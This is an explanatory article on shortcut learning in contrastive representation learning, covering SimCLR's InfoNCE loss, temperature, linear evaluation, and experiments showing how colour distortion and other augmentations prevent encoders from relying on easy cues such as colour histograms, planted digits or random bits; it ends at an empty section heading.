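# Strong data augmentation as a remedy for shortcut learning in contrastive representation learning

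## What is contrastive learning, and what counts as a shortcut in it?

Contrastive learning trains a neural network on data without labels. The network receives two altered copies of the same input, such as two crops of one photograph, and learns to match them among copies of other inputs. The purpose is to produce an encoder, a network that turns an input into a vector of numbers (its representation, or embedding) from which someone can later build a classifier with few labels. However, the matching is often easy. Two crops of a photograph tend to have the same overall colours, so an encoder that records little besides colour can match them well while holding almost no information about what the photograph shows. Researchers call such an easy cue a shortcut. The usual remedy is strong data augmentation, which alters the copies more heavily at random. For example, randomly changing the colours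 of each copy prevents the network from matching them by colour.

### One training step

SimCLR, introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020), is a simple example of the procedure. Each training step takes a batch of N images (4,096 by default) and makes two views of each, applying a separate random augmentation for each view, for a total of 2N views. An augmentation is a random crop, enlarged to the original size and sometimes flipped, followed by a random colour distortion and a blur. The two views of one image form a positive pair. For any given view, the 2(N − 1) views of the other images serve as negatives, so nobody has to collect negatives separately.

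Each view then passes through the encoder, by default a standard image network called ResNet-50, which outputs a representation *h* of 2,048 numbers. A much smaller network, the projection head, maps *h* to a vector *z* of 128 numbers, and the loss uses only *z*. The program computes the cosine similarity between each pair of *z* vectors in the batch, which is their dot product after both are scaled to length 1. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The training task, instance discrimination, is to use these similarities to pick out a view's partner from the 2N − 1 other views. The loss measures how badly the network does this, and gradient descent adjusts the encoder and the head together to lower it. After training, the user discards the head and keeps the encoder.

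Some shortcuts come from the training setup rather than the images. SimCLR spreads a batch over many processors, and its ResNet-50 network contains batch normalisation, a kind of layer that rescales its values using averages over the images on one processor. Both views of an image are on the same processor, so these averages can reveal information about which views belong together. The SimCLR paper warns that a network can use this information to match views better without improving its representations. SimCLR prevents this by computing the averages over all processors.

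### The loss

For each view, the loss is the cross-entropy that an ordinary classifier uses, with the candidate views in the place of classes. Write s⁺ for the similarity of the positive pair, s₁⁻ to sₘ⁻ for the similarities with the m negatives, and τ for a positive number, the temperature. The InfoNCE loss is then

$$\ell = -\log \frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} e^{s_i^-/\tau}}$$

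The SimCLR paper calls its version of the InfoNCE loss NT-Xent. The original 2018 InfoNCE loss compared plain dot products without a temperature. Kim and Kim (2025) explain in *Temperature-Free Loss Function for Contrastive Learning* that later papers usually call the SimCLR version InfoNCE too. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) still describes InfoNCE as widely used.

Suppose, for example, that the positive pair has similarity 0.8, the two negatives have similarities 0.6 and 0.1, and the temperature is 0.5. The three exponentials are e^1.6 = 4.95, e^1.2 = 3.32 and e^0.2 = 1.22, which add up to 9.49. The fraction 4.95/9.49 = 0.52 can be read as a 52% probability on the true partner, and the loss is −log 0.52 = 0.65. Giving all three candidates equal probability would produce a loss of log 3 = 1.10. If training lowers the nearer negative's similarity from 0.6 to 0.2, the loss falls to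 0.44.

Because the logarithm of a fraction is a difference, the loss splits into −s⁺/τ, which depends only on the positive pair, and the logarithm of the whole sum. In the example that is −1.60 + 2.25 = 0.65. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, gave the two parts the names that have stuck. Alignment means that the two views of an image have nearby embeddings. Uniformity means that the embeddings of all the images spread evenly over the sphere of vectors of length 1. They proved that, as the number of negatives M grows, the loss minus log M approaches

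$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\, e^{f(x)^\top f(x^-)/\tau}\Big]$$

where f(x) is the scaled embedding of a view x, x⁺ is its partner and x⁻ is a random other view. The alignment term on the left is lowest exactly when partners always coincide. An even spread over the sphere minimises the uniformity term on the right, provided that some encoder can achieve one. On a finite collection of images no encoder achieves both perfectly, since perfect alignment puts all the views of an image on one point and a finite set of points never covers a sphere. The split is also more than a way of rewriting the formula. When Wang and Isola trained encoders directly on simple measures of alignment and uniformity, the representations were comparable to those from the contrastive loss or better.

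The temperature τ controls how much each negative counts. In the example, the negative at 0.6 accounts for 73% of the total push against negatives when τ = 0.5. At τ = 0.1 it accounts for more than 99%, and the negative at 0.1 has almost no effect. Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, derived these weights and tested both extremes. As τ approaches zero, only the nearest negative counts, and a network they trained with that limiting loss learned nothing useful. As τ grows without bound, all negatives count equally, and training with that limiting loss gave 48.1% accuracy on a 100-class set of photographs, compared with 75.1% at τ = 0.3.

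Choosing a temperature between the extremes involves a trade-off. A low temperature spreads the embeddings out, but the nearest negatives are often pictures of the same kind of thing, and pushing those apart destroys structure that a later classifier could use. Wang and Liu got their best results at 0.2 or 0.3, while the SimCLR paper reports that 0.1 was the best of four values in one comparison on ImageNet, the standard benchmark of labelled photographs. There is probably no value that is right in general, since Kim and Kim show that a given temperature's effect on the gradient changes with the number of candidates.

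### Shortcuts, competing features and suppression

Two crops of a photograph of a dog on a beach might each contain some sand, some pale blue water and part of the dog. The crops then share a colour mix and an object, and either would be enough to pair them up if the other photographs in the batch show forests, kitchens and streets. In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen, Luo and Li (2021) use the term "competing features" for features that both views share and that could each solve the task. Their example is also colour distribution and object class.

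Now suppose that the encoder picks up the colour mix early. The loss is already low, and learning about dogs would reduce it little further. Feature suppression is the failure to represent one useful feature because another already solves the training task. According to *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun and colleagues, 2021), the features that survive are often the intuitively simpler ones, such as colour rather than shape. The paper formally defines suppression as total, meaning that the embeddings have the same distribution whatever value the feature takes. Psychologists have found a similar effect in animals, called blocking. An animal that has linked a flash of light with food sometimes fails to link a second cue that predicts the food equally well.

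In contrastive learning, a shortcut is a feature that solves the training task but does not help with the tasks for which someone wants the representation. Whether a feature is a shortcut therefore depends on the intended use. The colour mix of a beach photograph is a shortcut for someone who wants to recognise dogs, but it is most of what matters to someone sorting holiday pictures by scenery, for whom a dog in the picture is a distraction.

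The InfoNCE loss depends only on the similarities between embeddings and on which views came from the same image, so it doesn't favour the dog over the sand. Wang and Liu show this by swapping the positions of two images' embeddings, along with those of their augmented views. The loss stays the same because the swap only reassigns the same similarities to different images. Yet one arrangement may place two dogs side by side, and the other a dog next to a kettle. Wang and Liu argue that contrastive encoders still learn some of the meaning of images, which they attribute to heavy augmentation and the abstraction that convolutional networks are good at, rather than to the loss.

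Robinson and colleagues proved a related result for an idealised setting in which features vary independently, each one spreads evenly over the sphere, and the number of negatives is unlimited. In that setting, an encoder can reach the lowest possible loss whether it suppresses a given feature or keeps its values apart. The split into alignment and uniformity makes this plausible. If colours filled the sphere evenly, an encoder that output colour alone would be perfectly aligned and uniform. Real colour mixes surely do not fill a sphere evenly, so the theorem alone does not predict what a real encoder will do. But real training does not require a perfectly even spread. Finding one partner among the 8,191 other views in a default SimCLR batch takes about 13 bits, and the SimCLR paper observes that colour histograms alone are enough to tell images apart.

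The term "shortcut" comes from supervised learning, where people supply the labels. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data resembling the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons were in the other two corners. The network learned to classify by position, and on new images without that pattern it did no better than chance. A better-known example is a classifier that recognises cows on grass but misses them on a beach.

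In these cases the label defines what the network should detect. A network that detects grass instead of cows gets the label right only because most photographed cows stand on grass. Labelled examples can still leave the intended rule ambiguous, and Geirhos and colleagues stress that no network could infer from the stars and moons alone that the rule was shape. But whoever trains the network can add labelled pictures of cows on beaches, which increases the loss of a grass detector.

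The contrastive task itself doesn't correct a model for relying on colour. The model has to identify which views come from the same photograph, and colour is a correct way to do that. Adding photographs with similar colours makes the task harder but doesn't make colour a wrong way to do it. Augmentation can still change what two views of the same photograph have in common.

### Linear evaluation, and what it can miss

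An encoder can reach a low loss by using a shortcut, so researchers test the representation separately. In linear evaluation, they freeze the encoder, train a linear classifier on its representations with labelled data, and report the accuracy on held-out images. A linear classifier only weighs and adds the numbers in the representation, so it has little capacity to work out what the encoder left out. A network that is better at matching can score lower in linear evaluation. In the SimCLR paper's comparison of temperatures, a network trained at τ = 0.05 picked the right partner 90.5% of the time and reached 59.7% in linear evaluation on ImageNet. At τ = 0.1, matching accuracy was lower (87.8%) but linear evaluation accuracy was higher (64.4%). The network with the highest matching accuracy (92.1%), which was trained without scaling the vectors to length 1, had one of the two lowest linear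 evaluation scores (57.0%).

The loss is computed on *z*, the output of the projection head, but linear evaluation uses *h*, the layer before the head, because *h* scores more than 10 percentage points higher. The head discards information. The SimCLR paper added random quarter-turns to the augmentations and trained small networks to predict which of the four rotations had been applied to a view. Their accuracy was 67.6% from *h* and 25.6% from *z*, barely above the 25% expected by chance. A feature can therefore be lost from the vectors that the loss compares and remain in the representation that people use.

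A linear evaluation score should also be compared with that of an untrained network, which can do better than chance. In an experiment by Chen, Luo and Li with handwritten digits on a large canvas, a network with random weights scored 18%, while guessing among ten digits gives about 10%. Robinson and colleagues found that a linear classifier could read colour from an untrained encoder with high accuracy.

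Linear evaluation has decent support as a general measure. *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification* (Marks, Knott and colleagues, 2024) compared 26 pretrained models on eleven datasets. Linear evaluation on ImageNet was, on average, the best predictor of how the models would rank on other datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.85. For users who plan to fine-tune (retrain the whole encoder on their own labels), fine-tuning on a small share of the ImageNet labels predicted the ranking better. *Big Self-Supervised Models are Strong Semi-Supervised Learners* (2020) also reports a linear correlation between linear evaluation accuracy and fine-tuning accuracy, though only among variants of one network family.

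*A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark* (2019) is much less favourable to linear evaluation. With 1,000 labelled examples per task, a network taken from an image generator beat two self-supervised encoders in linear evaluation and lost clearly to both after fine-tuning. Two other encoders, trained partly without labels, trailed a fully supervised one by 1–2 percentage points with fine-tuning and by 4–5 in linear evaluation. The encoders held useful information in a form that no linear classifier could separate. For shortcuts, this objection matters more than a good average correlation, because suppression concerns one particular feature, and averages over datasets can hide it.

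Later work supports this. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that richer probes can reveal information that a linear readout misses. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) notes that in encoders that process an image as a grid of patches, much of the signal stays spread over the patches, so a classifier that reads one summary vector can miss it. The linear classifier's settings can also change the result considerably, and *Rethinking Evaluation Protocols of Visual Representations Learned via Self-supervised Learning* (2023) reduced this sensitivity by normalising the representations first.

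A low linear score for dogs therefore means that dogs are hard to read off the representation, though the encoder may still hold information about them. A high score covers only the labelled feature, so an encoder may classify every dog correctly and hold nothing about the beach. To detect suppression, Robinson and colleagues used artificial images with known colour, shape and texture, and measured a separate linear readout for each feature.

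## Why was stronger augmentation proposed, and what did the first experiments show?

Researchers ran into easy cues before contrastive learning became popular. In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) trained a network on pairs of square patches from the same photograph. The network had to work out which of the eight positions around the first patch the second came from. They hoped it would have to learn about objects to do this well, because anyone who recognises a cat's ear and a cat's paw knows roughly where one is relative to the other.

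### Colour fringes in patch tasks

A network can infer the relative positions of two neighboring patches from a line or texture that continues from one into the other, without knowing anything about objects. Doersch and colleagues therefore left a gap of about half a patch between the two patches and shifted each one at random by up to 7 pixels. However, some of the patches that the network treated as similar came from the same place in different photographs, regardless of what those photographs showed.

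The cause was the camera lens, which focuses different colours slightly differently. One colour channel (usually green) is shrunk slightly towards the centre of the image relative to the others. This mismatch produces faint green and magenta fringes that grow towards the borders. A network that detects the fringes can work out where each patch was in the image, and from that the relative position of the two patches.

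To check this, Doersch and colleagues trained another network to predict a patch's coordinates within its photograph. It was not very accurate overall, but on the best 10% of images its average error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. They then removed the green–magenta part of every pixel's colour. If p is a pixel's red, green and blue values, and a = (−1, 2, −1) is the direction from magenta to green, the corrected pixel is

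$$p' = p - \frac{a \cdot p}{a \cdot a}\,a$$

Pure green, (0, 1, 0), becomes the grey (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and magenta, (1, 0, 1), becomes a lighter grey. Red and blue remain distinct from each other. The correction raised the error to 0.321, removing a little over half of the network's advantage over guessing. Some of the remaining advantage may have come from the content of the patches, since sky, for example, is usually at the top of a photograph.

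Their other remedy was to replace two of each patch's three colour channels, chosen at random, with faint noise. The two remedies worked about equally well. On a standard object-detection benchmark, networks pretrained with them scored 45.7 and 46.3, compared with 39.8 for the same architecture without pretraining.

*Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations by Solving Jigsaw Puzzles* (2016) found similar problems in a task where the network rearranges shuffled tiles. Neighbouring tiles have similar brightness and contrast, so the paper rescaled each tile to the same mean and spread. It also left gaps between tiles to break up continuous edges and mixed grey images into the training data to make colour fringes less useful. The paper used the word "shortcut" in nearly the sense it now has in contrastive learning.

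Mundhenk, Ho and Chen (2017), in *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning*, pointed out that removing colour information makes it hard for a network to learn colour patterns, because it never sees the colour channels together. They instead separated each image into lightness and colour and blurred only the colour, which smears out the fringes but leaves a red bird red. After fine-tuning on bird species, where colour patterns matter, the network pretrained with blurring reached 64.3% accuracy, against 62.3% with channel dropping. The gain on car models was about half as large.

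Mundhenk and colleagues also turned some photographs upside down and required the network to detect this. The fringes remained, but the same pattern now indicated one corner in an upright photograph and the opposite corner in an inverted one, so a network relying on fringes alone would be wrong half the time.

### The colour-histogram argument

Doersch and colleagues had considered a task closer to contrastive learning, in which the network would detect photographs with one patch replaced by a patch from elsewhere. They rejected it as trivial because differences in colour and lighting would reveal the swap. In the task they chose, both patches came from the same photograph and shared its colours, so overall colour could not reveal their arrangement. In instance discrimination, the negatives come from other photographs, which usually have different colours, so the network can use colour to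 tell them apart.

SimCLR creates its positive pairs by random cropping. Several earlier contrastive methods had used special network architectures to set up their training tasks, for example by restricting how much of the image one part of the network could see. According to the SimCLR paper, cropping produces the same kinds of task more simply. The network has to relate a part to the whole when one crop lies inside the other, and neighbouring parts to each other when the crops lie side by side. But cropping hardly changes the image's colours.

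A colour histogram counts the pixels at each colour intensity. The two beach crops from the previous section would have similar histograms, so an encoder could pair them by computing little more than their histograms. Chen and Hinton (2020), in *Advancing Self-Supervised and Semi-Supervised Learning with SimCLR*, describe this as a trivial form of agreement between views.

Their remedy is to distort the colours of each crop separately, because applying the same distortion to both would leave their colours matched. SimCLR randomly changes the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, and sometimes converts the crop to grey. One beach crop might come out dark and greenish and the other grey, so their histograms would no longer match well. To pair them, the encoder would have to use something that survives the distortion, such as outlines or the arrangement of the dog's parts.

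The direct evidence for this argument was limited. The SimCLR paper plots histograms for several crops of two photographs, with and without colour distortion. The plots illustrate the idea, but they don't show how well histograms could identify one photograph among thousands, or whether a trained encoder uses them. The paper says only that networks "may exploit this shortcut", and its main experiments test whether colour distortion improves the representation.

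### Single and paired augmentations

The first of these experiments compared seven augmentations, alone and in pairs: cropping, colour distortion, cutout (which blanks out part of the image), Sobel filtering (which keeps mainly edges), noise, blur and rotation. ImageNet photographs vary in size, so the training program has to crop and resize them anyway, which makes it hard to study another augmentation without cropping.

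To test augmentations, the SimCLR paper first randomly cropped and resized each photograph. It kept the resulting image as one view and applied the augmentation under test to a copy to make the other. With colour distortion alone, the two views showed the same scene, pixel for pixel, in different colours. With cropping alone, one view was a further crop of the other, in the same colours.

The table gives linear evaluation accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent.

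| Augmentation | Alone | After cropping |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping | 33.1 | – |
| Colour distortion | 18.8 | 56.3 |
| Sobel filtering | 4.0 | 46.0 |
| Noise | 9.8 | 39.9 |
| Blur | 2.6 | 35.0 |
| Cutout | 25.6 | 33.9 |
| Rotation | 2.6 | 30.2 |

No single augmentation produced a good representation, even though the encoders could match the views almost perfectly. Combining augmentations made matching harder and led to much better representations. Cropping followed by colour distortion was the best pair by about 10 percentage points, and reversing the order gave nearly the same result (55.8%).

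The gains from adding a second augmentation to cropping also follow roughly the order one would expect if colour matching were cropping's main weakness. Blur, cutout and rotation leave most of the colours in place, and each gained at most 2 points. Noise changes the colour histogram somewhat and gained 7. Sobel filtering discards most of the original colours and gained 13, and colour distortion gained 23.

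But linear evaluation doesn't show which feature an encoder used to match views. An encoder trained on crops alone might score 33.1% because it relied on colour histograms or on some other easy cue that colour distortion and Sobel filtering also disturb. Telling these apart requires measuring the features separately, as later researchers did by planting known features in images. The gain can also be explained without shortcuts. For example, Cui, Wen and Wang (2025) argue in *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* that stronger augmentation brings views of different images of the same class closer together.

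The SimCLR paper acknowledges that the one-sided design lowers accuracy, but says it should have little effect on the comparison between augmentations. A later experiment supports this. For *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020) trained their own copy of SimCLR with both views augmented. It reached 40.3% with cropping alone and 64.2% with cropping and colour distortion. The gain of 23.9 points is close to the 23.2 points in the one-sided experiment.

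### Varying the strength

The paired experiment compares training with and without colour distortion. To test the effect of its strength, the SimCLR paper again augmented both views and varied how far the colours could change, from one eighth of the standard setting to the full setting. It also trained supervised networks on ImageNet labels with the same augmentations. All the networks were ResNet-50s. The table gives their ImageNet accuracy in per cent, measured by linear evaluation for SimCLR.

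| Colour distortion | SimCLR | Supervised |
|---|---|---|
| Strength 1/8 | 59.6 | 77.0 |
| Strength 1/4 | 61.0 | 76.7 |
| Strength 1/2 | 62.6 | 76.5 |
| Strength 1 | 63.2 | 75.7 |
| Strength 1 with blur | 64.5 | 75.4 |
| AutoAugment | 61.1 | 77.1 |

SimCLR improved with each increase in strength, though the last doubling added only 0.6 points. Adding blur gave another 1.3. The supervised networks fell from 77.0% to 75.7% over the same range, and to 75.4% with blur. Part of that fall may be due to their short training, since the paper notes that longer training improves their results with stronger augmentation by about 0.5 points.

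AutoAugment, in the last row, is a more elaborate set of augmentations that its developers found by searching for what works in supervised learning. It gave the best supervised result but was worse for SimCLR than plain colour distortion at half strength. Researchers therefore could not assume that the augmentations that worked best with labels would also work best for contrastive learning. An augmentation with no benefit for supervised learning could still help contrastive learning considerably.

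The shortcut explanation accounts for this difference fairly well. Training with labels can penalise a network for relying on colour, but the contrastive task can't, so colour distortion helps more in contrastive learning. The table alone can't confirm this explanation, because the same pattern would appear if augmentation had any other benefit that labels already provide.

The table also has no row for zero colour distortion, so it doesn't show the effect of removing distortion entirely. Increasing the distortion from one eighth of the standard strength to full strength added 3.6 points of accuracy. In the experiments of Grill and colleagues, removing colour distortion lowered SimCLR's accuracy by 22.2 points. These figures are not exactly comparable, because the strength table used 100 training passes over the images and the later experiments used 300. But they suggest that most of the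 early benefit came from using any colour distortion at all, and much less from making it strong.

These results helped make heavy colour distortion a standard part of contrastive learning in 2020. A fully trained SimCLR reached 69.3% accuracy with a ResNet-50, compared with 66.2% for CMC, an earlier contrastive method. Later that year, Grill and colleagues' BYOL reached 74.3%. BYOL kept SimCLR's augmentations and added solarisation, which inverts the brighter pixels.

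### Removing augmentations from SimCLR and BYOL

BYOL uses no negatives. It trains an online network, which receives one view of an image, to predict the output of a target network, which receives another view of the same image. The loss is the squared distance between the prediction and the target's output, after scaling both to length 1. Gradient descent changes only the online network, and the target's weights are a slow moving average of the online network's weights. In principle both networks could reach zero loss by outputting the same vector for every image, but Grill and colleagues did not find this happening in practice.

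Grill and colleagues expected BYOL to depend less on augmentation than SimCLR because the two losses reward different information. In SimCLR, once colour is enough to separate an image from the negatives, there is little to gain from learning anything else. In BYOL, any information in the target's output can improve the online network's prediction, even if the two views have identical colour histograms. The target does not need to be good. When they trained a network to predict the outputs of a fixed network with random weights, it reached 18.8% in linear evaluation, while the random network scored 1.4%.

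They then removed augmentations from BYOL and from their own copy of SimCLR. The table gives linear evaluation accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent, averaged over three runs, with the drop in percentage points in brackets.

| Augmentations | SimCLR | BYOL |
|---|---|---|
| Full set | 67.9 | 72.5 |
| Without blur | 65.2 (−2.7) | 71.2 (−1.3) |
| Without colour jitter | 63.7 (−4.2) | 71.8 (−0.7) |
| Without conversion to grey | 61.9 (−6.0) | 70.3 (−2.2) |
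| Without either colour change | 45.7 (−22.2) | 63.4 (−9.1) |
| Cropping only | 40.3 (−27.6) | 59.4 (−13.1) |

Removing colour jitter (random changes of brightness, contrast, saturation and hue) lowered SimCLR's score by 4.2 points, and removing the conversion to grey lowered it by 6.0. Removing both lowered it by 22.2 points, more than twice the sum of the separate losses. Either colour change therefore prevents much of the loss from removing the other. This would be expected if both disrupt the same cue, because the encoder can rely fully on matching colours only when neither change is present. BYOL shows the same pattern with smaller losses.

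The result also helps explain why the strength of colour distortion made only a modest difference in the SimCLR paper's experiment. Removing jitter while keeping the conversion to grey reduced SimCLR's performance about as much as cutting the colour distortion to one eighth did in that experiment. Fairly weak colour distortion seems enough to prevent the worst outcome.

Grill and colleagues took the smaller accuracy losses as support for their explanation of BYOL, and suspected that the absence of negatives was one of the main reasons BYOL lost less. But the comparison can't isolate that reason, because BYOL also has a slowly changing target network and an extra prediction layer. In another experiment, they added negatives back to BYOL and matched its usual accuracy after tuning the temperature. Training that version on crops alone would better test whether negatives make an encoder depend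 on colour distortion.

BYOL still lost 9.1 points without the colour changes, so they are needed even without negatives. The size of the loss seems to depend on the data. *Towards Efficient and Effective Self-Supervised Learning of Visual Representations* (2022) trained BYOL without colour jitter on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and accuracy fell by 3.4 points, compared with 0.7 on ImageNet. With a second training task, recognising rotations, the fall was only 0.61 points. Colour helps little with that task because rotating an image doesn't change its colours, so the encoder has to learn something about the image's layout even when colour is enough to match the views.

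## What happens when augmentation leaves a shortcut intact?

Colour distortion works against colour matching because researchers identified the cue and found a way to change it while keeping objects recognisable. Chen, Luo and Li studied what happens when the usual augmentations leave an easy cue intact. They added features to images and controlled how well those features distinguished one image from another. They then used linear evaluation to measure what the encoder had learned about the added features and about the rest of the image.

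### Digits printed over photographs

The DigitOnImageNet dataset combines ImageNet photographs with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. Each photograph has one digit added to its pixels at nine fixed places. SimCLR then applies its usual crops and colour distortions. The paper doesn't include a reason for using nine copies, but a crop can easily miss a single copy and will seldom miss all nine. Colour distortion may change a digit's brightness or hue, but not its shape. Both views of a photograph therefore almost always show the same digit.

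Chen, Luo and Li varied the number of distinct digits from one to 60,000, counting two different handwritten sevens as two digits. If every photograph carries the same digit, the digit is useless for matching. With 64 distinct digits, each photograph in a batch of 1,024 shares its digit with about 16 others, so the digit narrows the possible matches but doesn't identify the right one. With 60,000, about 98% of the photographs have a digit that is unique in the batch, and an encoder that recorded only the digit could match nearly every view.

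As the number of distinct digits grew, SimCLR's representations became better for recognising digits and much worse for recognising the objects in the photographs. Changing the batch size or the depth of the projection head barely changed this trade-off. Supervised networks trained on the same images with ImageNet labels lost very little accuracy, so the objects were still recognisable with the digits present.

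The design also controls for how much of each photograph the digits cover. Nine copies of one digit cover roughly the same area whether the dataset uses one digit or 60,000, so object accuracy probably falls because the digit reveals more about which photograph it is on. The rise in digit accuracy is weaker evidence of competition, because more varied handwriting would help almost any network to recognise new digits.

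### A large digit next to a small one

DigitOnImageNet adds digits to photographs, whereas the competing features in the MultiDigits dataset are both MNIST digits. They lie at random positions on a canvas of 112 by 112 pixels. One is always 20 by 20 pixels, and the other ranges from 20 by 20 to 80 by 80. Chen, Luo and Li trained a ResNet-18 with random crops as the augmentation, then tested its representation on canvases with a single digit. The table gives linear evaluation accuracy on the small digit, in per cent.

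| Width of the other digit (pixels) | SimCLR, τ = 0.2 | SimCLR, τ = 0.05 | Supervised | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98.7 | 97.8 | 99.1 | 16.5 |
| 30 | 98.8 | 97.6 | 99.2 | 16.7 |
| 40 | 98.3 | 96.2 | 99.2 | 16.6 |
| 50 | 87.5 | 96.5 | 99.2 | 16.6 |
| 60 | 24.9 | 88.5 | 99.1 | 16.6 |
| 70 | 19.8 | 74.5 | 99.1 | 16.9 |
| 80 | 20.3 | 39.9 | 99.0 | 16.5 |

At a temperature of 0.2, the small digit remains easy to read from the representation until the other digit is about 40 pixels wide. Accuracy on the small digit then collapses, and at 60 pixels it is not far above that of an untrained network. Accuracy on the larger digit never falls below 98.7%, so the encoder still learns to recognize digits in general.

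A large digit often covers part of a small one, but this occlusion is not the problem, since supervised training on the same kind of canvas kept accuracy on the small digit at 99.0% or more. The presence of several objects is not the problem either, since in a companion experiment with digits of equal size, SimCLR scored 98.9% whether the training canvases held one digit or eight, and 96.4% with sixteen.

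Cropping may be part of the reason the encoder learns the small digit poorly. A random crop is more likely to include part of an 80-pixel digit than part of a 20-pixel one, so the two views share the large digit more often. But crops also miss the small digit when the other digit is just as small, and the encoder then learns both almost perfectly. It seems to learn the small digit poorly only when a more reliable cue is available.

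Lowering the temperature to 0.05 delayed the collapse, but accuracy on the small digit still fell as the competing digit grew. With the largest competitor, accuracy on the small digit was 39.9% instead of 20.3%. When the digits were equal in size, the lower temperature reduced accuracy by about one percentage point. Robinson and colleagues later studied temperature more closely as a way to control which features an encoder learns.

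### Random bits in extra channels

The amount of information in a handwritten digit is hard to quantify, so Chen, Luo and Li built a third dataset, RandBit, in which they could set the amount. Each image has extra channels besides the usual colour ones, and these hold a random number in binary, one digit per channel. For example, with ten extra channels, the number 613 is written as 1001100101, so the first channel is 1 at every pixel, the next two are 0 at every pixel, and so on. Writing the number in binary makes it easy for a network to learn.

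The augmentations change only the original channels, so both views of an image carry exactly the same number, however heavily the program crops or recolours the picture. The number is unrelated to what the picture shows, so learning it can't help a later classifier.

On MNIST, linear evaluation accuracy dropped quickly after a few bits were added. The drop was just as severe on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 15 bits reduced the representation to a level at which, according to the paper, the network did not use the image at all.

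The amount of planted information was often somewhat smaller than the number of channels suggests, because different images can draw the same random number. Telling apart all 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 takes only about 15.6 bits, so even thirty random bits can't carry more than that about which training image is which.

### Why a few bits are enough

Chen, Luo and Li attribute the damage to saturation of the loss: after the encoder has learned a few easy bits, learning more hardly lowers the loss. The reasoning starts from the size of the task. One yes-or-no answer can halve a set of candidates, so picking one image out of N takes about log₂ N bits. In a batch of 1,024 images that is 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. (Counting the two views of each image separately adds one more.)

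The InfoNCE loss has a matching limit. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, proved that the loss gives a lower bound on the mutual information between two views, which is the amount that one view reveals about the other. If I is the mutual information, K the number of candidates including the correct one, and ℓ the average loss, then

$$I \ge \log K - \ell$$

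The loss can't go below zero, so the right-hand side can't exceed log K. Two views may share far more information than that, since photographs contain so much detail. But once an encoder identifies the partner with certainty, recording the rest doesn't lower the loss any further.

Random bits use up this limit quickly. In a batch of 1,024 images, an encoder that records the random bits perfectly and nothing else can distinguish an image from those with different bits, but not from those with the same bits. The table gives the loss that would remain if the images with different bits added nothing to the sum in the loss.

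| Random bits | Other images with the same number (average) | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 | 7.62 |
| 5 | 32 | 4.16 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.86 |
| 15 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Ten bits are not quite enough to identify the matching view, because the numbers are random and on average one other image in the batch has the same number. With 15 bits, such matches are rare. Learning to recognise the picture could then lower the loss by at most 0.03, compared with 7.62 if there were no random bits. This agrees well with the finding that fewer than 15 bits were enough to make a network ignore the pictures in CIFAR-10. Real losses stay above these ideal values because cosine similarity has a limited range, so thousands of mismatched views each add a little to the sum in the loss.

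Chen, Luo and Li also tested saturation on images that contained only k random bits. They dropped the alignment term of the loss and kept only the term that spreads embeddings out. The loss stopped improving once k reached a few bits. Changing the batch size or temperature shifted this point slightly, and longer training made little difference.

Increasing the batch size raises the limit very slowly, because each extra bit requires doubling the batch. Going from 128 images to 1,024, the range in the MNIST experiment, raises it from 7 bits to 10. Chen, Luo and Li give the example of 30 bits, which would need a batch of more than a billion (2³⁰) images. Few datasets are that large. Even a batch containing all of ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million training images would raise the limit to only about 20 bits.

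### Why the encoder learns the easy bits

Saturation limits how much shared information can lower the loss, but it doesn't determine which features the encoder learns. An encoder could get the 10 bits it needs from the picture alone and ignore the random bits. The argument therefore holds only if the encoder also learns easy features first. On the project page for their paper, Chen, Luo and Li report that the network learns the added bits quickly and then stops improving.

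Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, offer a theoretical reason for this preference. They analysed a linear encoder trained with a simpler loss related to InfoNCE, on data with one feature for the class and others unrelated to it. When the embedding has too few dimensions for all the features, and the unrelated ones vary more from image to image than the class feature does, some encoders with the lowest possible loss still represent the class. But the one among them with the smallest weights leaves the class out entirely.

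Gradient descent often favours simple solutions. When Xue and colleagues used it to train linear encoders, the results matched the theorem. As they made an unrelated feature more variable, the encoder dropped the class feature at about the predicted point. They acknowledge that it is still unclear whether gradient descent favours small weights in general or some other kind of simplicity.

Their theory predicts that a larger embedding should reduce suppression, so they reran the MNIST version of RandBit with the original code and embeddings of different sizes. More random bits made suppression worse, as before, and larger embeddings reduced it. But with 15 random bits, a larger embedding did not solve the problem. This fits the saturation argument, since room for more features helps little if learning them barely lowers the loss.

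Strong effects also appeared with far fewer bits. On CIFAR-10 images with two random bits, a very narrow ResNet-18 reached 34.4% accuracy on the ten classes, and a version 32 times as wide reached 76.7%. Widening only the last part of the narrow network by a factor of 16 gave 58.1%. Some of these gains are probably unrelated to suppression, because a wider network would usually do better on ordinary CIFAR-10 images too. But two bits are far too few to saturate the loss in batches of 512 images, which takes 9 bits. If suppression explains the narrow network's low accuracy, limited room in the embedding is a more likely cause than saturation.

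### What did not prevent the suppression

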